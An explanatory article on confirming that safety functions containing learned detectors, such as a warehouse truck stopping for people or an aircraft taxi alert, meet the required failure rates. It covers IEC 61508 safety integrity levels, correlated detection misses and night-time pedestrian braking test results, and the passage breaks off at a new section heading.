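# Independent confirmation that a safety function reduces risk as required in all its conditions of use

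## What a safety function is and how its effect is measured

A safety function is an action that a machine, vehicle or plant must take to reach or maintain a safe state when a particular hazard arises. In a chemical plant, a sensor, a controller and a valve shut off the flow into a tank before the pressure bursts it. In a workshop, a switch stops the saw when someone opens the guard. Each function must lower one risk by a stated amount. To confirm that it does, someone must show that the whole function, from the sensor to the valve or brake, works in every condition its makers specify. People other than the developers then judge the evidence.

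Engineers call the field functional safety. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes in seven parts. The current edition dates from 2010, and the IEC closed the vote on one part of a third edition on 13 November 2026.

Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the doubts people had when programmable controllers were introduced. Software was harder to understand and verify than wiring, and its faults could stay hidden for a long time until particular operating conditions triggered them. The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, nevertheless set out how to use software in safety systems. People now raise similar objections to learned components, whose behaviour developers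 fit to examples instead of writing it out as rules. These components usually come with good test scores, but a score alone does not show whether the safety function containing the component reduces risk enough.

### A truck that must stop for people

A driverless truck carries pallets around a warehouse. A camera on its front feeds a neural network trained to detect people. When the network detects a person in the truck's path, the truck must stop. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international safety standard for such vehicles, defines the path as the area swept by the truck, its load and any trailer, so an overhanging pallet widens the path.

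A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a heavy truck in motion. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The safe state is a truck at a standstill. A demand is an occasion when the truck needs the safety function because someone is in its path and only stopping will prevent contact. Failing to stop on a demand is a dangerous failure, while braking for a shadow is a safe failure. IADC Lexicon's *Safety Function* gives a process-industry definition that ties each function to "a specific hazardous event". On that reading, stopping for a person and stopping at the edge of a loading dock are two safety functions, even though they use the same brakes, and each needs its own evidence.

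The detector is only one part of the safety function, and the parts depend on each other. The camera has to deliver a usable image, the network has to find the person in it, the decision logic has to command a stop, and the brakes have to stop the truck and its load in the distance that remains. In an invented but plausible example, a truck travels at 2 metres per second, and 0.3 seconds pass between the person coming into view and the brakes engaging. The truck covers 0.6 metres in that time. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared it needs another 2 metres, so it stops in 2.6 metres. On a slippery floor that halves the deceleration, it needs 4.6 metres. If the network first reports the person at 4 metres, it works as intended in both cases, but on the slippery floor the truck still hits the person.

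The rules for these trucks once left that gap open. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from a German testing and certification company, compares the 2020 edition of the truck standard with the European standard manufacturers used before it. The older standard required the detection device to "generate a signal" that the brakes could use to stop the truck. The newer one requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland points out that this change in wording obliges the assessor to look at the whole system, including the brakes.

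A claim can also be narrow. The 2020 edition leaves out people who walk up to the truck or step sideways into its path. The 2023 edition applies to intended use and to misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but not to the additional hazards of freezer stores, extreme climates or zones open to the public. A warehouse owner who reads "stops for people" on a data sheet may well assume that the claim covers more situations than it does.

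### From a tolerable risk to a required reliability

The specification of a safety function gives the action the system must perform and how dependably it must perform it. IEC (2022), in an overview of its own standard, gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, with a risk reduction of 150. Hazard analysis determines the action, and risk assessment determines the required dependability.

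The second half is called safety integrity. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* reproduces the standard's definition, which is the probability that a safety-related system carries out its safety functions satisfactorily "under all the stated conditions within a stated period of time". The probability therefore applies only to those conditions and that period. If a truck's specification includes wet floors and night shifts, a probability that holds only for dry floors and daylight does not measure its safety integrity. The railway definition, in Electropedia's *safety integrity* (2017), adds a stated operational environment.

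The arithmetic is simplest where demands are rare. Suppose that, without protection, overpressure in a tank would injure someone once in 10 years on average, and that the owner can tolerate such an injury once in 2,000 years. The risk reduction factor is the first frequency divided by the second:

(1/10) ÷ (1/2,000) = 200

If a single safety function has to provide all of this reduction, it may fail on at most one demand in 200, which is a maximum probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005. If several measures provide the reduction together, their individual risk reduction factors can be multiplied only if a fault in one measure leaves the others intact.

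IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level covers a range of PFD for functions that face less than one demand a year on average. For functions that face more frequent demands, or that work continuously as part of normal operation, each level covers a range of the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

| SIL | PFD, rare demands | Risk reduction factor | PFH, frequent or continuous demands |
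|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The tank's 0.005 falls in SIL 2. The lower ends of the SIL 4 bands are the lowest targets the standard allows for a single system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part that defines the standard's terms, says these limits reflect what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, while many railway signalling functions depend on it.

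How does a designer predict the PFD of real equipment? The difficulty is that a safety function on standby can break without anyone noticing. A valve that has rusted open looks exactly like a healthy open valve until someone tests it or the pressure rises. Let such hidden dangerous faults arise at a constant rate λ per hour, and let a technician test the function every T hours and repair whatever is broken. Just after a test the chance that the function is down is close to zero. Just before the next test it is about λT, provided that λT is small. The average over the interval is half of that:

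PFD ≈ λT / 2

This holds for a single channel (one sensor, one controller and one valve, with no backup) only if the test reveals every dangerous fault. If the whole chain has a failure rate of 0.000002 per hour and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0088.

That figure is also in the SIL 2 band, but it is too high for the tank. At a PFD of 0.0088, the injury would occur about once in 1,140 years, and the owner can tolerate it only once in 2,000. The upper limit of a SIL band is ten times the lower limit, so a certificate that gives only the level doesn't show whether a particular function meets its target. Testing every six months would halve the PFD to about 0.0044, which would meet the target. Lundteigen adds that more frequent testing compensates for a device's lack of reliability by shortening the time a fault stays hidden, without making the device itself more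 reliable.

### The target for the truck

A warehouse truck meets people far more often than once a year, so the target for its safety function is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Suppose that a hypothetical truck has one demand every 10 operating hours, and that the risk assessment allows 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour for the whole function. This is the upper limit of the failure rate for both SIL 2 and performance level d, a grade on the parallel scale in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. TÜV Rheinland reports performance level d for both person detection and braking control.

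Ten hours per demand means 0.1 demands per hour, and so

0.000001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.00001

The truck may fail to stop for one person in 100,000. If it harmed every person it failed to stop for, the risk reduction factor would be 100,000.

One failure in 100,000 demands is the strictest PFD in the table, at the far end of SIL 4, yet the truck's function is only SIL 2. The table's two columns are separate scales, and confusing them leads to serious errors. If the truck were built to the tank's PFD of 0.005, which is also SIL 2, it would fail to stop for someone every 2,000 hours, or about every twelve weeks of round-the-clock work.

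The allowance covers the whole chain, so if faults in the camera, the controller and the brakes use up 40 per cent of it, the network can cause at most six misses in a million demands. A miss means that the truck does not stop for a person in its path, not that the network overlooks them in a single image. The number of misses allowed per demand also depends on the site. In an aisle where someone is in the path every hour, the same hourly limit allows one miss in a million demands, even though the truck is unchanged. The limit applies to each truck, so a fleet of 100 that runs day and night at exactly this limit would produce a dangerous failure about every 14 months.

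### Failures that do not come from wear

The formula with λ and T describes random hardware failures. IEC 61508 distinguishes these from systematic failures, which make up most of what could go wrong with the truck's detector. Ladkin (2018) quotes the relevant clauses in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware; in Ladkin's gloss, "your kit breaks". Every other failure of a safety-related system counts as systematic. It follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or the like will remove it. Repair does not help, because the repaired unit has the same flaw. Recreating the cause can reproduce the failure.

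If a camera breaks after six years, that is a random failure. A network that overlooks people crouching beside a pallet in low light fails systematically. The failure will recur with the next person who crouches there, and it is present from the first day in every truck that uses the same network. Demands on the safety function still occur by chance, so over many months the misses may look random and can be described by a rate. But that rate depends on both the network and the warehouse, so it changes when the lighting or the work changes.

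Systematic causes are common in ordinary control systems too. IEC cites a study by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plant and machinery. The study traced 44 per cent of the incidents to specification, 15 per cent to design and implementation, and 6 per cent to installation and commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the failures therefore originated before the systems entered service. The percentages are imprecise because the sample is small, but wear cannot explain this pattern.

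A good hardware figure is therefore only part of meeting a SIL. Lundteigen sets out three sets of demands. The calculated PFD or PFH must fall within the band. The hardware must tolerate a minimum number of faults, a rule that guards against the use of optimistic failure rates in the calculation. Developers must also use methods, tools and checks that grow stricter with each level, to keep systematic faults few enough to neglect. This last set has no numerical measure and is justified by industry experience. IEC concedes that in general nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it lets a developer claim the numerical target once the function meets all the requirements of the standard.

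That approach is workable for conventional software, but it leaves a gap for the truck. The allowance of one miss in 100,000 has to cover mainly systematic failures, and the standard gives no way to calculate a rate for those. Someone has to find that rate by observation or bound it by argument.

### What a test score measures

Developers train the truck's network on images in which every person has been marked by hand, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the marks. They hold back other marked images as test data and count how many of the people in them the network finds. When the test images come from the same source as the training images, such as the same three warehouses filmed over the same months, the score is the network's in-distribution performance. It measures how well the network handles more images of the same kind, which helps developers detect a network that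 has merely memorised its training images.

### Three ways of confirming

IEC 61508 distinguishes three activities that people treat as one in everyday speech. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from The 61508 Association, a British industry body, explains how they differ.

Verification checks that the output of each development step meets the requirements for that step. For example, an engineer measures whether the decision logic commands the brakes within the time the design allows, or whether the brakes reach the deceleration in their data sheet. The network's test score is also a form of verification, and it shows, at best, that one component meets the requirement its developers set for it.

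Validation shows that the finished system meets the safety requirements specification in every respect. For the truck, a tester would load it, put a dummy in its path, and check whether it stops before contact on the floors, in the light and at the speeds given in the specification. The 61508 Association warns against confusing validation with commissioning, whose purpose is to get the system working.

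Verification and validation both take the requirements as given. If nobody wrote down that people crouch, a truck that does not respond to crouching people can pass both. Functional safety assessment is an evidence-based investigation to judge the functional safety actually achieved, and the assessor also asks whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient. The 61508 Association argues that assessors need broad experience for this because the most serious faults tend to lie in areas that nobody has addressed. It says specifications commonly lack the actual demand rate, the speed of response and the criteria for a successful action. For the truck, these are the ten-hour figure, the stopping time and the words "before contact". If any of them is wrong, the target of one in 100,000 is meaningless.

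Lundteigen describes an assessment in which one or two assessors sample the main documents and question the people involved. They prepare for a few days, visit for a day or two, and then recommend accepting the system, accepting it with qualifications or rejecting it. A review this short can find a missing requirement or a test that nobody ran, but it cannot produce the evidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 100,000. That evidence has to exist before the assessors arrive.

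Even this review may be optional for a truck maker. When the 61508 Association wrote its guidance in 2019, the two machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, did not explicitly require a functional safety assessment. The Association advised managers who do without an assessment to arrange an equivalent review, since a regulator will want evidence that they have the risks under control.

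## Why per-image accuracy does not give the chance of failure when needed

The truck is allowed to fail to stop for one person in 100,000, but its network is scored on individual images. Developers usually report recall, the share of the objects present that the network finds. The camera takes many images while a person is in the path, so a network with a recall of 0.9 might detect everybody in time and miss each person only in occasional images. A network with the same recall might instead detect nine out of ten people in every image and never detect the tenth.

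Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies methods from safety software to language models and points out that failure rates per image, per trip and per hour are not interchangeable. Converting one to another requires an assumption about how errors follow each other. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does such a conversion for an aircraft and states his assumptions clearly enough for a reader to check what happens if they don't hold.

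### From a target per flight to a score per image

While the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs, which mark the parts of the airport closed to the aircraft. An alert warns the crew when a sign is near. The pilots are the main safeguard because they look out for the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. A faulty alert therefore counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 0.001 per flight hour.

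A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. Pai takes most of the numbers from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues. The share for missed signs is 0.0004 per flight. An aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average, so he halves the figure to 0.0002 per taxi operation, or one failure in 5,000 encounters with a sign.

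The network has twelve images in which to recognise each sign. That number depends on how fast the aircraft taxis (up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second), how quickly the pilot reacts (3 seconds), how hard the aircraft brakes (up to 6 metres per second squared) and how far away the sign is when recognition has to start (85 metres). At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for recognition.

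A simple rule then decides whether to raise the alert. If the network finds the sign in at least six of the twelve images, in any order, the system confirms it. The alert therefore fails when the network misses seven or more. Let p be the probability of missing the sign in one image, and suppose that each miss is independent of the others. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

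P(alert fails) = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses, and the rest of the term is the probability that it misses exactly those images. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The other five terms bring the total to about 0.00005, so the alert fails about once in 20,000 encounters, a quarter of the rate the target allows.

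Pai works backwards through the formula from the target of 0.0002 and finds that p can be at most about 0.124. He rounds this down to 0.1 and so requires the network to have a recall of at least 0.9 on the test data. The threshold of six detections is also a choice. His graph shows that requiring seven would lower the tolerable miss rate to roughly 0.09, and requiring only five would raise it to roughly 0.18.

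A recall of 0.9 is a modest requirement for a network, yet such a network can be part of a function that fails only once in 20,000 encounters. This improvement depends entirely on the misses being independent.

### The same recall with grouped errors

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that low sun shines into the camera in 1 per cent of encounters, and that the network then misses each image with a probability of 0.9. In the other 99 per cent it misses each image with a probability of about 0.092, which keeps the average miss rate at 0.1 and the average recall at 0.9:

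0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.092 ≈ 0.1

Within each group the misses are still independent, so the binomial formula applies to each group separately. In glare, the probability of seven or more misses is 0.9995. Without glare it is 0.00003. Over all encounters:

0.01 × 0.9995 + 0.99 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.010

The alert now fails in about 1 per cent of encounters, which is 200 times as often as with independent errors and 50 times as often as the target allows. Nearly all the failures happen in glare. A developer who pools all the test images and calculates recall would get the same result as with independent errors.

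Glare is a fairly mild example. A recall of 0.9 means an average of 1.2 misses in twelve images. If every failed encounter has exactly seven misses and all other encounters have none, the alert fails in 1.2 ÷ 7, or 17 per cent, of encounters. If every encounter has one or two misses, the alert never fails.

| How the misses fall (average recall 0.9 throughout) | Chance that the alert fails in an encounter |
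|---|---|
| One or two in every encounter | 0 |
| Independently from image to image | 0.00005 |
| Independently, but far more often in the 1% of encounters with glare | 0.010 |
| In all twelve images of one encounter in ten | 0.10 |
| In exactly seven images of some encounters, never in the rest | 0.17 |

So the recall requirement, taken alone, leaves the failure probability anywhere between zero and 17 per cent.

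### Why misses come in runs

The aircraft's twelve images span little more than a second, so if the sun blinds the camera in the first, it will very probably do so in the twelfth.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that lasting features of an object and its surroundings mostly determine whether a detector finds it. In their example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a detector using lidar (laser ranging) follows a car for some time, loses it for three time steps and then finds it again. The detector probably loses the car because it is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light.

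They then calculate how three misses in a row would change a tracker's estimate of the probability that the car exists. A tracker is the software that follows objects from one time step to the next. The estimate starts at 99.9 per cent. If the tracker treats misses as independent events with a probability of 5 per cent each, the estimate falls to 11 per cent, although the car is still on the road. If its model allows for a car becoming undetectable for a while, the estimate falls only to 87.5 per cent.

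Control engineers knew about this problem before neural networks were widely used for detection. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, observed that physical quantities such as temperature move along a "trajectory", so a program that runs repeatedly receives similar inputs each time and tends to repeat its errors. They also noted that the controlled system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors, and concluded that engineers should define failure over several successive runs. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, called the assumption of independence "often false". The assumption remains common because it makes the mathematics tractable. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency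 Braking Systems* (2023) uses it for a car's emergency braking and notes that other work does too.

Combining images does help with some misses. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, handles what it calls detector flicker, the brief loss of a visible object because of motion blur or a change in the light. It uses prediction to carry a recently confirmed object forward for at most two consecutive frames. A rule that needs six detections in twelve images easily tolerates flicker of that length. The rule does not help with a longer miss like the one in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), where a detector missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames, long enough to fill three of the aircraft's twelve-image windows.

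A useful error model must therefore include at least how often the detector loses an object and for how long. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) sets these two values independently in driving simulations, so a simulated car can have the same detection rate with either brief or long gaps in detection. *PEM* (2023) also accounts for visibility, using a separate set of probabilities for losing and regaining an object at each visibility level.

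### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai acknowledges that his assumption of independence is weak, because the images from one approach are a correlated time series and the network always gives the same output for the same image, so its outputs are correlated too. He uses the assumption to set the requirements but does not allow it when verifying them. He requires developers to test the system with realistic, dependent image sequences against all ten requirements, the first of which is the limit of 0.0002.

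He argues that random errors lie somewhere between perfect behaviour and consistently wrong behaviour, so the requirements he derived from them meet the safety target "by construction". This holds only for the whole set of requirements, which includes the target itself. The network in the glare example meets the recall requirement, yet the alert fails 50 times too often. An assessor who receives only the recall figure therefore has evidence for a requirement that was derived by assuming errors are random.

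Another of the ten requirements limits the proportion of missed images in an encounter to 0.187, the binomial mean plus one standard deviation. An encounter in glare would exceed this limit. Even when misses are independent, however, about one encounter in nine exceeds it by having three or more, and the alert still works in nearly all of those encounters. The limit is therefore too strict for judging single encounters, and applying it to the average over many encounters would again not give the chance that the alert fails when needed.

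Pai also calculates how many test images are necessary to trust a measured miss rate. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n independent samples is likely to stray from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true miss rate. He sets it at 0.012, half the gap between the required 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124. The probability δ of exceeding that tolerance is 0.001. These values give a sample size of 26,393.

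If developers draw that many independent images from a distribution that matches real use, and measure a miss rate of 0.1, they can conclude that the true rate is at most 0.112. The chance that an unlucky sample has misled them is at most 0.001, which is separate from the rate at which the alert misses signs. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. Pai notes that other methods could need fewer images if their assumptions hold. Halving the tolerance of 0.012 would quadruple the number of images needed.

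The formula's requirement that images be independent is a serious practical obstacle. A team that films 2,200 approaches to a sign has 26,400 images, but these give much less information than the formula assumes, because images from the same approach are not independent. Zhao makes the same point about 2,000 dependent observations. The team could satisfy the formula by taking one image from each of 26,393 approaches, but it would then have no information on how misses group within an approach.

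The team can learn more from the same 2,200 filmed approaches by counting failed approaches instead of missed images. If misses are independent, it should expect about 0.1 failed approaches, so it will probably see none. In the glare example, it should expect 22. Showing that the chance of failure is within a limit as low as 0.0002 would take many more approaches, but 2,200 are plenty to reveal a problem as large as the glare.

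### Failure probabilities for a program that never varies

A trained network that has stopped learning gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so its misses are systematic failures. Engineers were arguing about whether it makes sense to give such failures a probability long before they had to assess neural networks.

Software does not corrode or fatigue as metal does, and Daniels and Tudor suggest in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that the only honest figure for its reliability is "either a '1' or a '0'". They quote the warning in DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Conventional aircraft projects set numerical targets for hardware but not for software, which they control through the rigour of its development. *Estimating the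 Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes similar wording from the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, which calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine.

The opposing argument places the randomness in the inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, treat a program as a fixed function that is either right or wrong on each input. Nobody knows which input will come next, only how often each kind tends to occur. The PFD is then the chance that an input drawn at random from real use is one the program gets wrong. Zhao writes this as a sum over all possible demands x:

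PFD = sum of P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the frequency of demand x in use, known as the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the function fails on x and 0 otherwise. If a network fails in every encounter with glare and in no others, and 1 per cent of encounters have glare, the PFD is 0.01, even though the network is deterministic. A program that uses random numbers also fits the definition, because the seed of its random number generator can count as another input, as in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

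The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The dispute is partly about wording. In a 2015 exchange preserved in a mailing-list message, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Littlewood, 2015), Tudor accepted that the environment is almost certainly random but insisted that the software is not, and so has no reliability. Littlewood offered him the phrase "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair", which suits the truck because its rate of misses depends on the warehouse as well as the network.

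Daniels and Tudor's more substantial objection is that statistical models assume a constant probability of failure from one run to the next. They describe a program whose counter overflows, so that it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If someone starts it on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. They add that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours.

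Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, answer that testing date-dependent software without a proper sample of dates is a textbook mistake, not a reason to give up statistics. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the examples violate conditions that anyone using the model has to check first. Littlewood and Strigini also describe a successful use of statistical testing, on the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The system had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. They agree with their opponents that nobody can demonstrate a figure like one in a billion before a system enters service. Daniels and Tudor cite almost 30 years of safe flying as evidence that process rules work, but that is also a statistical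 argument, and their critics consider it vague.

The case for random inputs seems stronger as a matter of definition. An overall target for a function with a learned part means nothing unless the learned part's errors count towards it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues similarly that standards set numerical targets with random faults in mind, but that systematic faults also add to the actual failure rate, and learned components are likely to have many. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and TÜV Rheinland, would give the learned component a share of the budget for random hardware failures. This counts the errors, but it also encourages engineers to treat them as independent, as failures of worn-out parts more or less are. The glare example shows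 how wrong that assumption can be.

The objection about constancy still holds, though, and it determines what should count as one trial. For software that remembers earlier inputs but returns to a known starting state after each use, Ladkin and Littlewood count the whole sequence of inputs between two resets as a single input. For the aircraft, the twelve images together are then one demand, which the alert either meets or fails, so correlation among the images no longer matters. Independence is needed only between demands. Littlewood and Strigini find that plausible for a reactor, where a year may pass between demands. It is less plausible for a truck with a demand every ten hours, because several people may walk through the same patch of glare during a sunny week.

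### What the score leaves out

Even a correct failure probability for the detector would not cover the rest of the safety function. Pai leaves the aircraft's emergency braking out of his calculation and assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no other objects that resemble a No Entry sign. Piazzoni and colleagues cite a March 2018 crash in which an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian in poor light. The investigation found that the car's decision-making could not cope with realistic errors in perception. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that perception and decision-making cannot be judged adequate or inadequate separately, because only the combination has to work.

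Among other things, per-image accuracy does not reflect when misses occur. The truck needs 2.6 metres to stop on a dry floor, so if a person comes into view at 4 metres, there are 1.4 metres to spare. If the camera takes ten images a second and the truck is travelling at 2 metres per second, the truck moves 0.2 metres between images, and seven misses at the start use up the whole margin. Seven misses after the truck has begun to brake would lower recall by the same amount but would probably do no harm.

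*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) converts recall into the average number of images before the first detection, and then into lost distance. If misses are independent, that average is 1 divided by the recall. This gives 1.1 images at a recall of 0.9, but 10 images, or 2 metres of travel for the truck, at the recall of 0.1 assumed in the glare example. A confirmation rule that requires six detections adds at least half a second after the first, during which the truck travels another metre.

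Losing an object after detecting it can also delay braking. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), attacks made the vehicle ahead disappear from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Because the disappearances were caused deliberately, the collision rate does not apply to ordinary driving, but a detector that loses a vehicle for natural reasons would leave the controller with the same gap.

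Recall does not count false alarms. A developer can usually raise recall by letting the detector report objects it is less sure of, but this also causes more braking for shadows. *TRIM* (2026) measures this trade-off for a monitor that checks an object detector. The monitor's false alarm rate was 0.24 when it had to catch half of the relevant cases, 0.64 when it had to catch 90 per cent and 0.76 at 95 per cent. At 99 per cent, every version tested had a rate above 0.9. The figures for a detector will differ, but the same trade-off applies. Pai's method does not yet include false alarms, and he says this makes his requirements too optimistic.

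Too many needless stops can make the truck dangerous, because they give staff a reason to switch the function off. If staff bypass it for five minutes in every eight-hour shift, it is off for about 1 per cent of the time. Assuming people step into the truck's path as often then as at other times, the bypass alone means the truck fails to stop for about one person in 100. This is a thousand times the failure rate it is allowed, however good the network is.

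Recall also gives every object equal weight. *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes an image with four objects, of which a detector finds two. Its recall is 0.5 whether the two it misses are in the vehicle's path or far off to the side. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle matters, but a car 50 metres behind and driving the other way does not. Similarly, Braband and Schäbe say that counting classification errors is not enough, and that weighting them by importance may be difficult.

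Weighting can also make a detector look better. In a rural scene with two objects, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores all the detectors much higher for safety than the usual metrics do, because the object they rarely detected was far away and irrelevant. How much a miss matters also depends on what the vehicle can do about it. The car that went undetected for 38 frames would have required braking at the study's maximum of 10 metres per second squared, but a gentle lane change would also have avoided it, which is not an option for a truck in a narrow aisle.

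*The missing link* (2021) proposes that developers first work out which patterns of misperception over time are hazardous for the vehicle, and then collect evidence on how often the detector produces them. For the truck on a dry floor, one such pattern would be seven consecutive misses from the moment a person comes into view at 4 metres. On a wet floor, or with a heavier load, fewer consecutive misses would be hazardous. Developers can count these patterns in recorded approaches and express the result in failures per demand, the same unit as the target.

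## Measured losses of performance outside the test data

Failures counted in recorded approaches predict failures in use only if the recordings resemble the conditions of use. Machine-learning researchers call a mismatch between the two distribution shift. The component receives inputs in different proportions from those in its training and test data, or kinds of input that the data lack. Moving the truck to another warehouse changes how often each kind of demand occurs, and so changes the PFD even though the network stays the same. The original test score isn't enough to calculate the resulting loss of performance, so it has to be measured. Outsiders have measured it for emergency braking in cars and for a hospital warning system.

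### Pedestrian braking in the dark

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is the nearest equivalent on public roads to the truck's safety function. A camera, often with radar, detects a person in the car's path, and the car brakes if the driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, at first rated these systems only in daylight. Nearly half of the systems it tested in 2021 models earned the top rating, "superior".

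IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) describes an analysis of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes, which compared identical vehicles with and without the system. The system lowered the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent, which is a risk reduction factor of 1 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.4. Among the roughly 650 crashes for which the lighting was known, it lowered the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent under artificial light. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, a weakness that the daylight ratings could not show. Three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

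IIHS then ran its daytime test on eight small SUVs in full darkness. Performance generally fell enough to lower a superior rating to "advanced", the next grade down, with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. A Volkswagen that used only radar did as well in the dark as in daylight, but it had been the worst of the eight in daylight. When IIHS introduced an official night test later that year, four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half got a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

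Newer systems have narrowed this gap. The American Automobile Association (AAA) repeated its 2019 night test with cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, which drove at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road. *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) reports that the cars avoided 60 per cent of the collisions, compared with none in 2019.

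Conditions other than darkness also mattered. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs from 2023 at 40 kilometres per hour towards a dummy on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints and along the limbs. The cars hit the dummy in 59 per cent of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent.

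The reflective strips follow a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them in any trial, although both slowed for plain black clothing in some lighting conditions. The Honda also never slowed for the reflective jacket, but the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for black clothing when there was no street lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may detect strips on a black background as separate segments instead of a whole human form, but they could not confirm the cause.

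They also suspect that manufacturers may be designing their software narrowly around the test dummies, because testing organisations around the world use dummies that meet the same specification. If so, an independent test gradually becomes another set of data that developers fit their systems to, and its results become as optimistic as the developers' own.

Kidd and Spivey chose their conditions to cover combinations of light and clothing, not to match how often each occurs, so the 59 per cent does not estimate how often these cars fail on the road. They also tested only three cars, and left open whether road workers' fluorescent vests would cause the same trouble as reflective strips on black clothing. AAA's test included professional high-visibility clothing, whose effect at night ranged from better avoidance to "a complete loss of detection", according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian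 Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. A detector with this fault could miss almost everyone on the night shift in a warehouse where all the workers wear such vests.

### Cameras in glare and dust

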